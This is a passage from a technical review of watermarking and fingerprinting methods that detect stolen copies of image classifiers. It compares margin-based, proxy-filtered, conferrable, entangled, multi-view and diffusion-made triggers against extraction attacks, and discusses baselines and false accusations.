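Kim and colleagues also measured the margins by searching for the smallest change that flipped a trigger's label. This gives an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller change. The bound was 5.9 brightness levels for the source model, slightly more than the five levels used in training. It was 2.4 for copies made with soft labels and about 2.0 for those made with hard labels, so copies kept about a third to two-fifths of the margin. A trigger with a narrow margin in the source model probably has little left after copying.

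In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, noisy trigger images had wide margins but copies did not inherit them. That result is compatible with these measurements if the margin matters mainly because of how the source model creates it. Noisy images share a visible pattern that the model can recognise separately from its ordinary classes. A single mislabelled photograph has no such pattern, so the model may have to use the features of the assigned class to give it a wide margin.

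### Later tests by other researchers

Two studies have since tested margin-based watermarking, with different results. *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, February 2026) tested five existing copying methods on a watermarked CIFAR-10 model. The copiers sent the model the whole training set and received hard labels. The copies' trigger accuracy was 51–58%, compared with an average of 0.6% for five independent models with different architectures. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it was 31–47%, compared with 4.6% for independent models.

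The CIFAR-10 figures are close to the earlier 51.3% for hard labels, but may not be fully independent of it. Luan and colleagues describe all their networks as ResNet-50s, yet their accuracies for the source model and for a plainly retrained copy match, to two decimal places, those Kim and colleagues measured with ResNet-34s. Some of the numbers may come from the original study. The ImageNet results have no counterpart in that study, so they are better evidence that the method works beyond small images.

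Luan and colleagues' own copying method starts from a network that has already learned general visual features without labels. It reduces trigger accuracy to around 8% when the copier queries the CIFAR-10 model with ImageNet photographs. When they instead trained the surrogate from random weights, trigger accuracy was higher at every number of queries, although the copy was less accurate on ordinary images. Planted labels can therefore be copied through foreign photographs with hard labels too, but this depends heavily on where the copy's features come from. This fits the VGG11 result, in which the copy also had good ordinary accuracy but probably used different features.

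In the other test, the copies did not inherit the mark. For *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues marked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and copied it with two methods, using 25,000 queries from a pool of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The copies agreed with the source model on 85 to 87% of test images, but their trigger accuracy was 10%, the same as for unmarked models. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the copies matched no triggers.

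This test used only ten triggers, so 10% means a single match, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation. If each trigger had a 72% chance of passing to the copy, as with the SVHN queries, a copy would match at most one of the ten less than once in ten thousand attempts. Foreign images in the query pool are also an unlikely cause, since Kim and colleagues got much higher trigger accuracy using only foreign images.

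The source model is a more likely cause. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 93.6% for an unmarked network and 87.8% for the source model in the original study. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a conflict between the method and data augmentation, the common practice of also training on flipped or shifted versions of each image. They also found that this source model's features for triggers and for ordinary images overlapped less than they did with the three other watermarks in the comparison. The triggers' features had therefore probably not mixed with those of ordinary images in their assigned classes, and without that mixing, a copy is unlikely to learn the trigger behaviour.

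## Special inputs selected because perturbed copies agree on them

Training a model to keep wide margins around planted triggers lowered its accuracy by about five points. An owner can avoid this loss by leaving the source model unchanged and searching for unusual inputs that copies are likely to label the same way. But independent models may label them the same way too.

### Filtering blended photographs through noisy copies

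*Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2024) searches for special inputs among blends of ordinary photographs. The owner needs a trained classifier and some images that weren't in its training data.

1. The owner makes 64 or more *proxy models* by adding random noise to the source model's weights.
2. The owner picks two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from different classes, draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes the blend $x^* = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2$.
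3. If the source model assigns the blend to a third class, that class becomes its expected label. A blend of a bird and a horse qualifies if the source model labels it "deer". Otherwise the owner discards it.
4. The owner keeps the blend only if every proxy also gives it the expected label.
5. The search continues until 100 blends have passed.

When $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1, the blend is almost an ordinary photograph that the source model gets wrong.

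The proxies stand in for surrogates that a copier might train, and they cost almost nothing because they need no training. If $\theta$ is the list of the source model's weights, a proxy has the weights

$$\theta' = \theta + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\Delta\|_2 \le \delta.$$

The length $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and Pautov and colleagues usually set its limit $\delta$ to 40. Their method can also require proxies to be about as accurate as the source model. They found that triggers carried over better without this requirement, so some of their proxies may have been poor classifiers.

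A rough calculation shows which blends pass. Let $s(x)$ be the gap between the source model's highest and second-highest class scores. If the noise is small and only the second-placed class can overtake the first, a proxy keeps the label with probability

$$p(x) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla_\theta s(x)\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and the denominator is the typical change in the gap. To have an even chance of passing 64 checks, a blend needs a gap of about 2.3 times that typical change. With 256 proxies, it needs about 2.8 times. The filter therefore selects inputs with a wide margin against changes in the weights, whereas margin-based training widens the margin against changes in the pixels.

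### What 64 agreements guarantee

If a random proxy agreed with the source model on some blend with probability 0.9, all 64 proxies would agree only about once in 850 tries. A full set of agreements is therefore evidence that the probability is higher. Pautov and colleagues turn this into a number with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. When all $m$ proxies agree, their lower limit is

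$$\hat{p} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 64 proxies, this is $0.025^{1/64}$, or about 0.94. With 256 proxies it is about 0.99.

They then prove that, with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$, a random proxy's expected accuracy on the $n$ triggers is at least $\hat{p}$. For 100 triggers, $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so this bound guarantees 94% agreement with only 0.6% confidence. Because the formula for $\hat{p}$ already halves $\alpha$, one could replace 0.95 with 0.975, but that raises the confidence only to 8%. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the 100 limits as independent, although the same 64 proxies check every blend.

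A union bound avoids both problems. The chance that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. For 95% confidence in all 100 limits, each needs $\alpha = 0.0005$. The lower limit then becomes $0.00025^{1/64}$, or about 0.88.

The owner keeps whichever blends pass the checks, but even this calculation assumes the owner chose the 100 blends beforehand. If every blend had a true agreement probability of 0.9, an owner who tried 85,000 of them would still find about 100 that passed, and the 0.94 limit would be wrong for every one. A valid union bound has to cover all the blends the owner tried. For 10,000 blends, it gives a limit of about 0.82 with 64 proxies and 0.95 with 256.

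A simpler remedy is to test the trigger set on new proxies not used in the selection. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average trigger accuracy of 1,000 new proxies has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true average by more than 0.04. This test requires no training, only running the proxies on 100 images.

These corrections still apply only to noisy versions of the source model. The lemma would cover surrogates if they had the same distribution as the proxies, but Pautov and colleagues found that their surrogates' weights lay outside the limit of 40. The average distances for CIFAR-10 source models were 44.7 to 54.8 with CIFAR-10 queries and 46.3 with SVHN queries, and those for CIFAR-100 source models were about 82.

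Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are in a different order. A newly trained surrogate can therefore have weights far from the source model's even if it copies the model's behaviour well. Experiments are needed to determine whether the selected blends work on such surrogates.

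### Copies made from familiar and unfamiliar images

Pautov and colleagues used a ResNet-34 as the source model and made ten surrogates under each condition. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over the ten surrogates.

| Queries | Answers used for training | Surrogate | Proxies used to select triggers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | ResNet-34 | 64 | 92.6% | 85.1 ± 6.3% |
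| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels and true labels | ResNet-34 | 256 | 99.4% | 78.0 ± 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | ResNet-34 | 64 | 94.9% | 73.7 ± 4.7% |
| SVHN | Soft labels | ResNet-34 | 256 | 73.0% | 77.7 ± 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Not clearly stated | VGG11 | 64 | 89.2% | 80.1 ± 3.9% |

The source model had 91.0% accuracy and, by construction, gave the expected label for every trigger. The accuracies are for the training dataset, which probably explains the 99.4%. On CIFAR-100, copies had trigger accuracies between 74.7% and 79.1%.

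Trigger accuracy with SVHN queries was only about seven points lower than with CIFAR-10 queries and soft labels. But the SVHN triggers had passed 256 checks instead of 64, so the gap might have been wider with the same filter.

Changing the copy's architecture to VGG11 lowered trigger accuracy by only five points, compared with 50 for the triggers planted by margin-based training. The list of settings gives the copy's training method only as "plain training", so it isn't clear what kind of answers the copy learned from. Independent VGG networks had much lower trigger accuracy, which suggests that the copy learned from the source model in some way.

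All ten surrogates in each row came from a single source model, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would change with another source model.

### How often independent models agree

An owner can calculate how many randomly assigned labels an unrelated model would match by chance, but has to measure this when the labels are the source model's own predictions. Pautov and colleagues tested independent networks of five types, all trained on CIFAR-10, and found average trigger accuracies of 53.3 to 58.2%.

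These figures are high, probably because some blends look like their expected class. If a mixture of a bird and a horse has the outline of a deer, any good classifier may label it a deer. The noisy proxies filter out labels that depend on the source model's exact weights, but not labels that every CIFAR-10 classifier would give.

One can correct for this as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, by measuring how far a copy's agreement has moved from the independent models' agreement towards perfect agreement. The independent models' baseline is 53.9% for ResNets and 58.2% for VGG networks.

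| Copy | Trigger accuracy | Share of the remaining distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 queries, soft labels | 85.1% | 68% |
| SVHN queries, soft labels | 77.7% | 52% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 queries | 80.1% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 queries, hard labels | 73.7% | 43% |

By this measure, the SVHN copies reproduced about half of the behaviour specific to the source model. Margin-based triggers had a lower raw score of 72% with SVHN queries, but their baseline was zero, so nearly all of that score reflects copying. They are therefore stronger evidence that a model can copy planted or unusual behaviour through house-number images.

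Pautov and colleagues also tested independent models trained on SVHN, which had trigger accuracies of only 12.7 to 14.0%. These models are a weak control for the SVHN copies because they were trained to classify digits and never learned to predict any CIFAR-10 classifier's labels. They can match the label "deer" only by predicting the digit in the same position in their list of ten outputs, which happens about 10% of the time by chance.

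A better control, which Pautov and colleagues don't report, would be to train a second source model on CIFAR-10, copy it using SVHN queries, and test that copy on the first model's triggers. The copy would be trained on the same house-number images and the same kind of answers, but nothing from the first source model. If it matched 45% of the triggers, the 77.7% would be strong evidence of copying. If it matched 75%, almost all of the apparent inheritance would be behaviour that CIFAR-10 models share. The second outcome is plausible, since Stanton and colleagues often got a similar result with this kind of control.

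### Searching with trained copies and independent models

An owner can also reject inputs on which independent models agree. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* did this before Pautov's method appeared, using trained networks instead of noisy ones. The owner trains 18 surrogates on the source model's answers and 18 independent models on true labels. If $S(x)$ is the share of surrogates that give an altered image the expected wrong label and $R(x)$ is the share of independent models that do, the image's *conferrability* is

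$$\text{Confer}(x) = S(x)\,\big(1 - R(x)\big).$$

The score is 1 if all the surrogates give the expected label and no independent model does. It is 0 if every model gives that label or no surrogate does.

The owner starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the conferrability score, move the source model away from its original answer, and keep the surrogates' answers close to the source model's. A dropout rate of 30% during the search makes the result less dependent on details of the 36 networks. The owner keeps only images that score at least 0.95.

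On CIFAR-10, the researchers then tested altered images on five new surrogates and five new independent models.

| Largest change allowed, as a share of the brightness range | New surrogates | New independent models | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

The images had almost perfect scores on the models used in the search, so much of their apparent selectivity disappeared on new models. This is the same selection problem as with the noisy proxies, but here the researchers measured its effect. Allowing larger changes made surrogates agree more often, but agreement among independent models rose even faster.

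Independent models agreed so often partly because some classes are easy to confuse. The search produced many cats that the source model labelled "dog" and many cars that it labelled "truck". Any network that misclassifies an altered cat is likely to label it "dog", so random guessing among ten classes is the wrong baseline for their agreement.

CINIC is an image collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but it also includes photographs from ImageNet. Surprisingly, copies made with CINIC queries matched more of the expected labels than copies made with CIFAR-10 queries, although they were about two points less accurate on ordinary images. Independent models trained on CINIC matched fewer of the expected labels than those trained on CIFAR-10, so using CINIC made copies easier to tell apart from independent models. But CINIC still contains animals and vehicles, so switching to it is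 a much milder change than switching to house numbers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images. This time, the search used networks with several architectures.

| Architecture | Copy's trigger accuracy | Independent model's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet-56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
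| VGG-19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

Each copy's trigger accuracy was 36 to 50 points higher than that of an independent model of the same architecture. VGG-19 inherited the fewest trigger labels, but independent VGG-19 models also matched the fewest, so its gap is similar to DenseNet's. Another copy, made with the method from *Knockoff Nets*, had 98% trigger accuracy but only 47.4% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 55.7% for the source model.

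Some copies did lose the triggers; adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 copy's trigger accuracy to 15%. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial training moves the boundary farther from ordinary images and makes it flatter, and that the training method affects the boundary more than the architecture does. This may explain the loss, because an altered image near the source model's boundary could fall well inside its original class in the copy.

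The triggers also disappeared when the copier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet32 and queried the source model with CIFAR-10 images, but they survived when the copier used the same network with only CINIC images. The researchers note that the pretrained network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the CIFAR-10 images, so it may have needed too few updates to pick up the source model's peculiarities. Greater data overlap made the copy less likely to inherit the triggers here, probably for this reason.

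### Mistakes that depend on the random seed

Two networks trained in the same way make different mistakes, even on unaltered images. The random seed sets the random numbers used in training, such as the starting weights. In *Seeds Don't Lie*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2022) tested whether copies inherit the mistakes that a particular seed causes. They trained 20 small networks on all the CIFAR-10 training images, changing only the seed. They then copied each network by querying it with a random half of those images.

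At least two of the 20 networks disagreed on 70.4% of the test images. On 9.96%, exactly one network was wrong and the other 19 were right. That network's copy gave the same wrong label on 1.57% of the test images, or about 16% of those unique mistakes. On average, each network made roughly 50 unique mistakes, and its copy repeated about eight of them.

Shams and colleagues chose these images because the other 19 networks did not make the same mistakes on them, so zero is too low a baseline. A new network would probably get some of them wrong. For an image that one network in 20 misclassified, Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from few observations gives $(1+1)/(20+2)$, or about 9%. The new network would also have to choose the same wrong class, which lowers the figure. However, the copies had seen only half of the training images and may have made more mistakes overall, which would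 raise it. The 16% therefore suggests some inheritance, but less than a comparison with zero would imply. Testing each network's mistakes on copies of the other 19 would give a better baseline.

This fits other evidence that copies inherit details of the decision boundary. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that a student trained on a teacher's answers reproduced the teacher's boundary better than an independent student did. However, networks trained from different seeds also share some properties. Somepalli and colleagues found similarity between separately trained networks, especially wide ones, and Paiton and colleagues found similar boundary curvature across seeds. Networks with equally curved boundaries can still give different labels, because the boundaries can be in different places.

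Shams and colleagues next tried to make the mistakes easier to inherit. They altered images on which the 20 networks disagreed so that the source model became more confident in its answers. The share of test images with an inherited unique mistake rose only from 1.57% to 1.77%, but average confidence in those mistakes rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

They also built a detector from such mistakes. The owner trains 30 copies and 30 independent models, and keeps the altered images on which the two groups differ most in their confidence in the source model's wrong label. For each of these images, a small classifier decides whether a suspect's confidence looks more like a copy's or an independent model's. The suspect's score is the share of images for which the classifier decides it looks more like a copy.

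Shams and colleagues tested the detector on 15 new copies and 15 new independent models, and repeated the experiment with 20 source models. The new copies came from a copying method that the owner hadn't used to build the detector. The results varied greatly with the methods used.

| Copies used to build the detector | Copies tested | Copies detected with no false alarms | False alarms if every copy is detected |
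|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning and distillation | Retraining | 91% | 5% |
| Transfer learning and retraining | Distillation | 52% | 84% |
| Transfer learning only | Distillation | 6% | 95% |

In the last row, a random copy still scored higher than a random independent model 92% of the time, but the detector could identify only one copy in 17 without flagging an independent model. In one case, the detector worked on copies with another architecture, finding 91% of DenseNet copies without a false alarm. With a different method for making the owner's copies, it found only 16%.

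### Using the source model's own mistakes

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) tries a much simpler test. The owner picks ordinary images that the source model gets wrong and checks whether a suspect model gives the same wrong labels. This requires no altered images, proxies or additional training.

They prove a limit on how often an independent model can share these mistakes. Let the source model have accuracy $a$, the suspect have accuracy $b$, and the two disagree on a share $d$ of all images. When they disagree, either the source model is wrong or it is right and the suspect is wrong. The second case can't occur more often than the suspect's total error rate, $1-b$. The suspect therefore gives a different label on at least

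$$\frac{d-(1-b)}{1-a}$$

of the source model's mistakes. If the source model is 90% accurate, the suspect is 95% accurate and they disagree on 10% of images, the suspect shares at most half of the source model's mistakes. The bound doesn't help if the two models rarely disagree or the suspect makes many mistakes of its own.

Godinot and colleagues compared the test with more complicated tests, using copies made from the source model's answers. Each test used 100 images and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent models as copies.

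| Images used | Soft-label copies detected | Hard-label copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| The source model's own mistakes | 78% | 46% |
| Altered images near its decision boundary (IPGuard) | 64% | 12% |
| Randomly chosen images | 46% | 7% |

SAC, the best of the more complicated tests, detected 81% of soft-label copies and 59% of hard-label copies. It also uses the source model's mistakes, but compares how similar a model's answers are across different images. Every test in the table detected all the unmodified stolen models, which have the same weights as the original. Godinot and colleagues therefore warn that benchmarks with many of these easy cases can overstate how well a test detects copies trained on the original's answers.

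### False accusations

The binomial test for randomly planted labels is unsuitable for Pautov's blends. It assumes that an innocent model matches about ten of the 100 expected labels, so it would flag almost every innocent CIFAR-10 model as a copy.

The owner has to set a threshold using the scores of real models instead. If scores on Pautov's triggers are roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 66% would wrongly flag about 2% of independent VGG networks as copies and miss about 5% of ResNet-34 copies made with hard labels. Raising the threshold to 70% would reduce the false positives to about 0.1% but miss about 21% of those ResNet-34 copies.

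A small test set can't show that false accusations are rare. The study of conferrable examples separated copies from independent models perfectly, but it tested at most ten new models of each kind. If the method falsely accused 26% of independent models, a test on ten of them would still show no false accusations about 5% of the time.

Even a known error rate can be misleading when few of the tested models are copies. Suppose an owner uses the source model's mistakes to test 1,000 models, ten of which are soft-label copies. At the rates Godinot and colleagues measured, the test would flag about eight of the copies and about 50 models that aren't copies, so roughly six out of seven flags would be false.

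Thresholds can also change a lot between experiments. When Liu and colleagues reimplemented the conferrable-example method on CIFAR-10, their threshold was 28% if based on independent models, 87% if based on copies, and 57.5% if set halfway between the two. In the original experiment, independent models averaged 42% even with the smallest changes to the images, so a 28% threshold would have classified the average independent model as a copy. An 87% threshold would have missed the average copy, which scored 85%. Liu and colleagues based the 87% threshold on copies made by further training the source model, which are unusually close to the original.

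Independent models trained on the same public dataset as the source model face the greatest risk because they share more of its weaknesses, as the comparison between CIFAR-10 and CINIC models showed. A fair control group must therefore include them.

Pautov and colleagues propose to reduce false accusations by also checking each blend on models whose weights lie farther from the source model than the limit $\delta$. They would treat these models as innocent and keep only blends on which the models disagree with the source model. But their experiments used a limit of 40, and the average distance was greater than that in every group of surrogates they measured. The rule would treat surrogates beyond the limit as innocent too. Raising the limit might bring independent models within it, so it would be safer to use networks known to have been trained independently, as the conferrable method does.

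All these calculations assume that the owner is honest. A dishonest owner can use the conferrable search to produce false evidence by leaving out the part that rejects inputs on which independent models agree. Liu and colleagues trained ten independent CIFAR-10 models and searched for altered images that fooled all ten, changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. A new model with a different architecture and separate training data gave the expected label for 94.3% of these images, above even the 87% threshold. Once the models were trained, generating the images took about 14 minutes.

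Publishing a timestamped commitment to the triggers in advance doesn't prevent false accusations, because a dishonest owner never needs access to the accused model. The owner's model can also be less accurate than the accused model. A model with 75% accuracy was enough to exceed the compromise threshold against one with 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge in an ownership dispute should train several independent models and reject any trigger set that identifies them as copies. This would also expose an owner who picked only blends on which independent CIFAR-10 models agree. The judge would have to limit the number of claims, because a dishonest owner could use repeated claims to copy the judge's models and design triggers that don't identify them as copies. Alternatively, the judge could generate the triggers from the owner's model when a dispute arises, so the owner could not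 choose them.

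## Trigger inputs tied to ordinary features, and marks placed in the answers

An owner who searches a finished model for special inputs has little control over how often independent models will agree with that model on them. Training the model differently, or changing the answers it sends out, gives the owner more control. But the copier still chooses the queries, so the copy has to learn the special behaviour from answers to images the owner didn't pick. The owner can train the source model to recognise triggers by the same features as ordinary images, so that ordinary answers also carry information about the triggers, or can put the mark into the answers themselves.

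### How shared features carry a trigger to the copy

A simplified calculation shows why shared features help. Suppose a network's last layer turns an image's features $h$ into class scores $Wh$, and the copy already has the same features and only needs to learn $W$. Split a trigger's features into $t = q + r$, where $q$ is a combination of the queries' features and $r$ is perpendicular to all of them. Then

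$$Wt = Wq + Wr .$$

The source model's scores on the queries determine $Wq$ but contain no information about $Wr$. For a geometric pattern planted in a digit classifier, $r$ is probably most of $t$, so the scores leave the copy's response to the trigger mostly undetermined. If $r$ is small, the copy's response is nearly right even if no query resembles the trigger. This is only a rough guide, because a real copy learns its own features.

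*Class-feature Watermark* includes a proof of a related failure for linear models. Its overlap score compares the average features of triggers with those of ordinary images, and it correlated with how many triggers the copies inherited. The score is the lowest cosine similarity between the two averages across all layers, where 0 means the features are perpendicular and 1 means they point in the same direction. A single layer that separates triggers from ordinary images is therefore enough to give a low score.

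### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed entangled watermarks in 2021. The owner pastes a small white block onto images from one class and labels them as another. Plain training would let the network detect the block separately. To prevent this, the owner adds a term called the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well two groups of points separate. The groups here are the triggers and the ordinary images of the class whose label the triggers receive. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $g_i$ its group, the loss over $N$ images is

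$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/T}} .$$

The fraction is the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own group, and the temperature $T$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. For example, if a trigger has one other trigger at squared distance 1 and one ordinary image at squared distance 4, it contributes about 0.05 to $S$ when $T = 1$. Moving the ordinary image to squared distance 1 raises the contribution to 0.69. The owner trains the network to classify correctly while making $S$ large, which mixes the two groups.

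Three later studies copied CIFAR-10 models marked this way. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the source model's own training images as queries. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The third study is *Class-feature Watermark*.

| Study | Queries | Answers | Copy's trigger accuracy |
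|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The source model's training images | Soft labels | 40.8 ± 22.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Soft labels | 39.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Hard labels | 8.9% |
| *Class-feature Watermark* | A few training images, plus ImageNet photographs | Not stated | 99.3–99.7% |

Data overlap can't explain these differences, because complete overlap gave 40.8% and mostly non-overlapping photographs gave over 99%. The number of triggers may matter more. In the most successful test, triggers made up 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images. The method also seems unstable, because repeating the same procedure gave very different results, with a standard deviation of 22 points in the first row.

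The method did worse on other tasks. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, copies had 15.8% trigger accuracy in one study and about 60% in another, while unmarked models had 14.3%. *Class-feature Watermark*, by Xiao and colleagues, points out that the method adjusts the temperature and the network's weights together, which makes it hard to balance the mark against ordinary accuracy.

### Photographs that resemble two classes

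Some photographs of one class naturally share features with another, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, call these *multi-view* images and use them as triggers. If a network learns to call this horse a dog because of its colour, a copy trained on the network's answers for real dogs of that colour can learn the same rule.

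The owner first trains an ordinary network and finds the 100 training photographs that it classifies least decisively, where the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's by the least. Each gets the runner-up's label. The owner then trains the source model with an extra loss term,

$$\frac{\alpha}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y')\in T}\big\|h(x)-\bar h_{y'}\big\| ,$$

where $T$ is now the trigger set and $\bar h_{y'}$ is the average feature vector of the class whose label the trigger received. This pulls the horse's features towards those of a typical dog.

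Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 source models on half of CIFAR-10's training images and usually queried them with the other half. All the surrogates started from random weights. They also tested margin-based watermarking.

| Queries | Answers | Surrogate | Multi-view triggers | Margin-based triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | ResNet-18 | 74% | 46% |
| Other half of CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | ResNet-18 | 56% | 10% |
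| SVHN | Soft labels | ResNet-18 | 67% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Not stated | VGG11 | 62% | 43% |

Most of the success comes from the choice of photographs and labels. Randomly chosen photographs with the runner-up label gave copies only 12% trigger accuracy, and the most clear-cut photographs gave 1%. Ambiguous photographs with random wrong labels gave 32%. Leaving out the extra loss term lowered trigger accuracy from 74% to 52% but made the source model nearly four percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. There may also be few suitable photographs. When Li and colleagues doubled the trigger set to 200, the number of triggers the copy matched rose only from about 75 to 88.

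An independent model might also give an ambiguous photograph its runner-up label. Li and colleagues compared copies with an unmarked model but reported only p-values. Margin-based triggers had a smaller p-value than multi-view triggers ($10^{-14}$ against $10^{-11}$) despite a lower score (46% against 74%). This makes sense only if the unmarked model already matched many of the multi-view triggers. Working backwards with a standard t-test on 100 triggers gives a baseline of just under 30% for the unmarked model. The hard-label result, 56% with a p-value of $10^{-4}$, implies almost the same figure.

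The SVHN copy closed slightly more than half of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement. This is close to the result for Pautov's blended photographs, which also had a high baseline.

The SVHN copies in this experiment were also unusually good at the ordinary task, with about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 64 to 73% in the earlier experiments with house numbers. The reason isn't clear. Even so, the margin-based copy gave only 39% of the planted labels, compared with the 72% that Kim and colleagues measured. The new source models were smaller and learned from half as many images, which may explain some of the drop. The original 72% therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of the method.

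On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, copies made with soft labels had 77% and 82% trigger accuracy. Copies made with hard labels had 9% and 6%, but the copying had failed, since their accuracy on ordinary images was only about 15% and 6%.

### Triggers that the source model gets right

The triggers described so far all have wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues instead use realistic pictures that ordinary classifiers misclassify, and train the source model to label them correctly. They make the pictures with a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce an image of the requested class.

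1. The owner asks for a class, such as "bird", and adjusts the starting noise so that the finished picture will fool an ordinary classifier.
2. At each denoising step, the owner changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
3. The owner makes final adjustments to the finished picture, with further denoising to keep it realistic.
4. The source model learns the picture with its correct label, "bird".

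The owner also tries to make the source model easy to imitate. The owner trains it to give similar answers when random patches of an image are missing, and raises the softmax temperature to make the soft labels more informative.

An accurate independent model might also recognise many of these pictures. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep a control group of generated pictures that still fool the source model, and subtract a suspect model's accuracy on the control group from its accuracy on the triggers. With this subtraction, unmarked models scored between −1% and 0.2%. However, a copy's score rises both when it reproduces the source model's unusual successes on the triggers and when it reproduces the source model's mistakes on the control pictures.

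Zhu and colleagues tested familiar and foreign queries for three methods. In MEA-Defender, another scheme, the triggers combine images from two classes.

| Source model | Queries | Diffusion-made triggers | MEA-Defender | Margin-based triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its own training images | 88.0% | 87.8% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own training images | 83.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
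| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 64.0% | 65.3% |

Foreign queries clearly improved the result for diffusion-made triggers, by 9 and 12 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to separating the queries from the training set, which fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that images the source model hasn't seen give copies higher fidelity. For the other two methods, most differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related, so this is a much weaker test than using house numbers.

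Changing the surrogate's architecture made almost no difference to triggers made with a diffusion model. When the source model was an EfficientNetV2, a newer image network, surrogates with the same architecture scored 81% and those with ResNet-18 scored 80%.

The study also found a simpler way for wrong labels to reach a copy. Strong marks of the older kind make the source model misclassify some of its own training images. The margin-based model misclassified 11.5% of its training images, and the MEA-Defender model 4.7%. A copier who queries those images receives wrong answers, and some of the images are probably close to the triggers. When Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified images from the query set, trigger accuracy fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for margin-based triggers and from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA-Defender. Much of the apparent transfer to unseen triggers therefore came from errors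 on images the copier had sent.

Diffusion-made triggers don't depend on this, since their source model classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly.

### A whole class of images from outside the task

The watermark in *Class-feature Watermark* uses varied triggers from outside the task. For a CIFAR-10 model, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes that aren't in CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same existing label. The source model learns this artificial class along with its ordinary task. The owner then trains it further with two added loss terms. One raises the cosine similarity between the average features of the artificial class and those of ordinary images at several layers. The other keeps the triggers' features close together in the directions that copying is most likely to distort.

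Even without these terms, a CIFAR-10 copy gave the planted label to 57.3% of the triggers. Adding only the similarity term raised this to 92.0%. Replacing that term with the soft nearest neighbour loss from entangled watermarks gave 73.3% and lowered the source model's accuracy by more than three points.

The often-quoted figure of at least 70.15% is for copies after someone has tried to remove the mark, and a trigger counts as a success if it gets either of two labels, although one result in the study is lower, at 64.67%. The table gives a simpler measure, the share of triggers that get the planted label in untouched copies.

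| Task | Artificial class | Copier's queries from outside the task | Copy's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes | Small ImageNet photographs | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-20 | Photographs from four ImageNet classes | Photographs from 100 other ImageNet classes | 82.7% |
| Imagenette | Photographs from ten other ImageNet classes | ImageNet photographs | 82.7% |
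| Encyclopedia entries | Entries written by a language model | News articles | 93.1% |
| Spoken commands | Recordings of words outside the task | Recordings of other words | 92.4% |

CIFAR-20 sorts the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups. Unmarked models scored between 7% and 15% on the two-label measure across the five tasks, so almost all of this agreement comes from copying.

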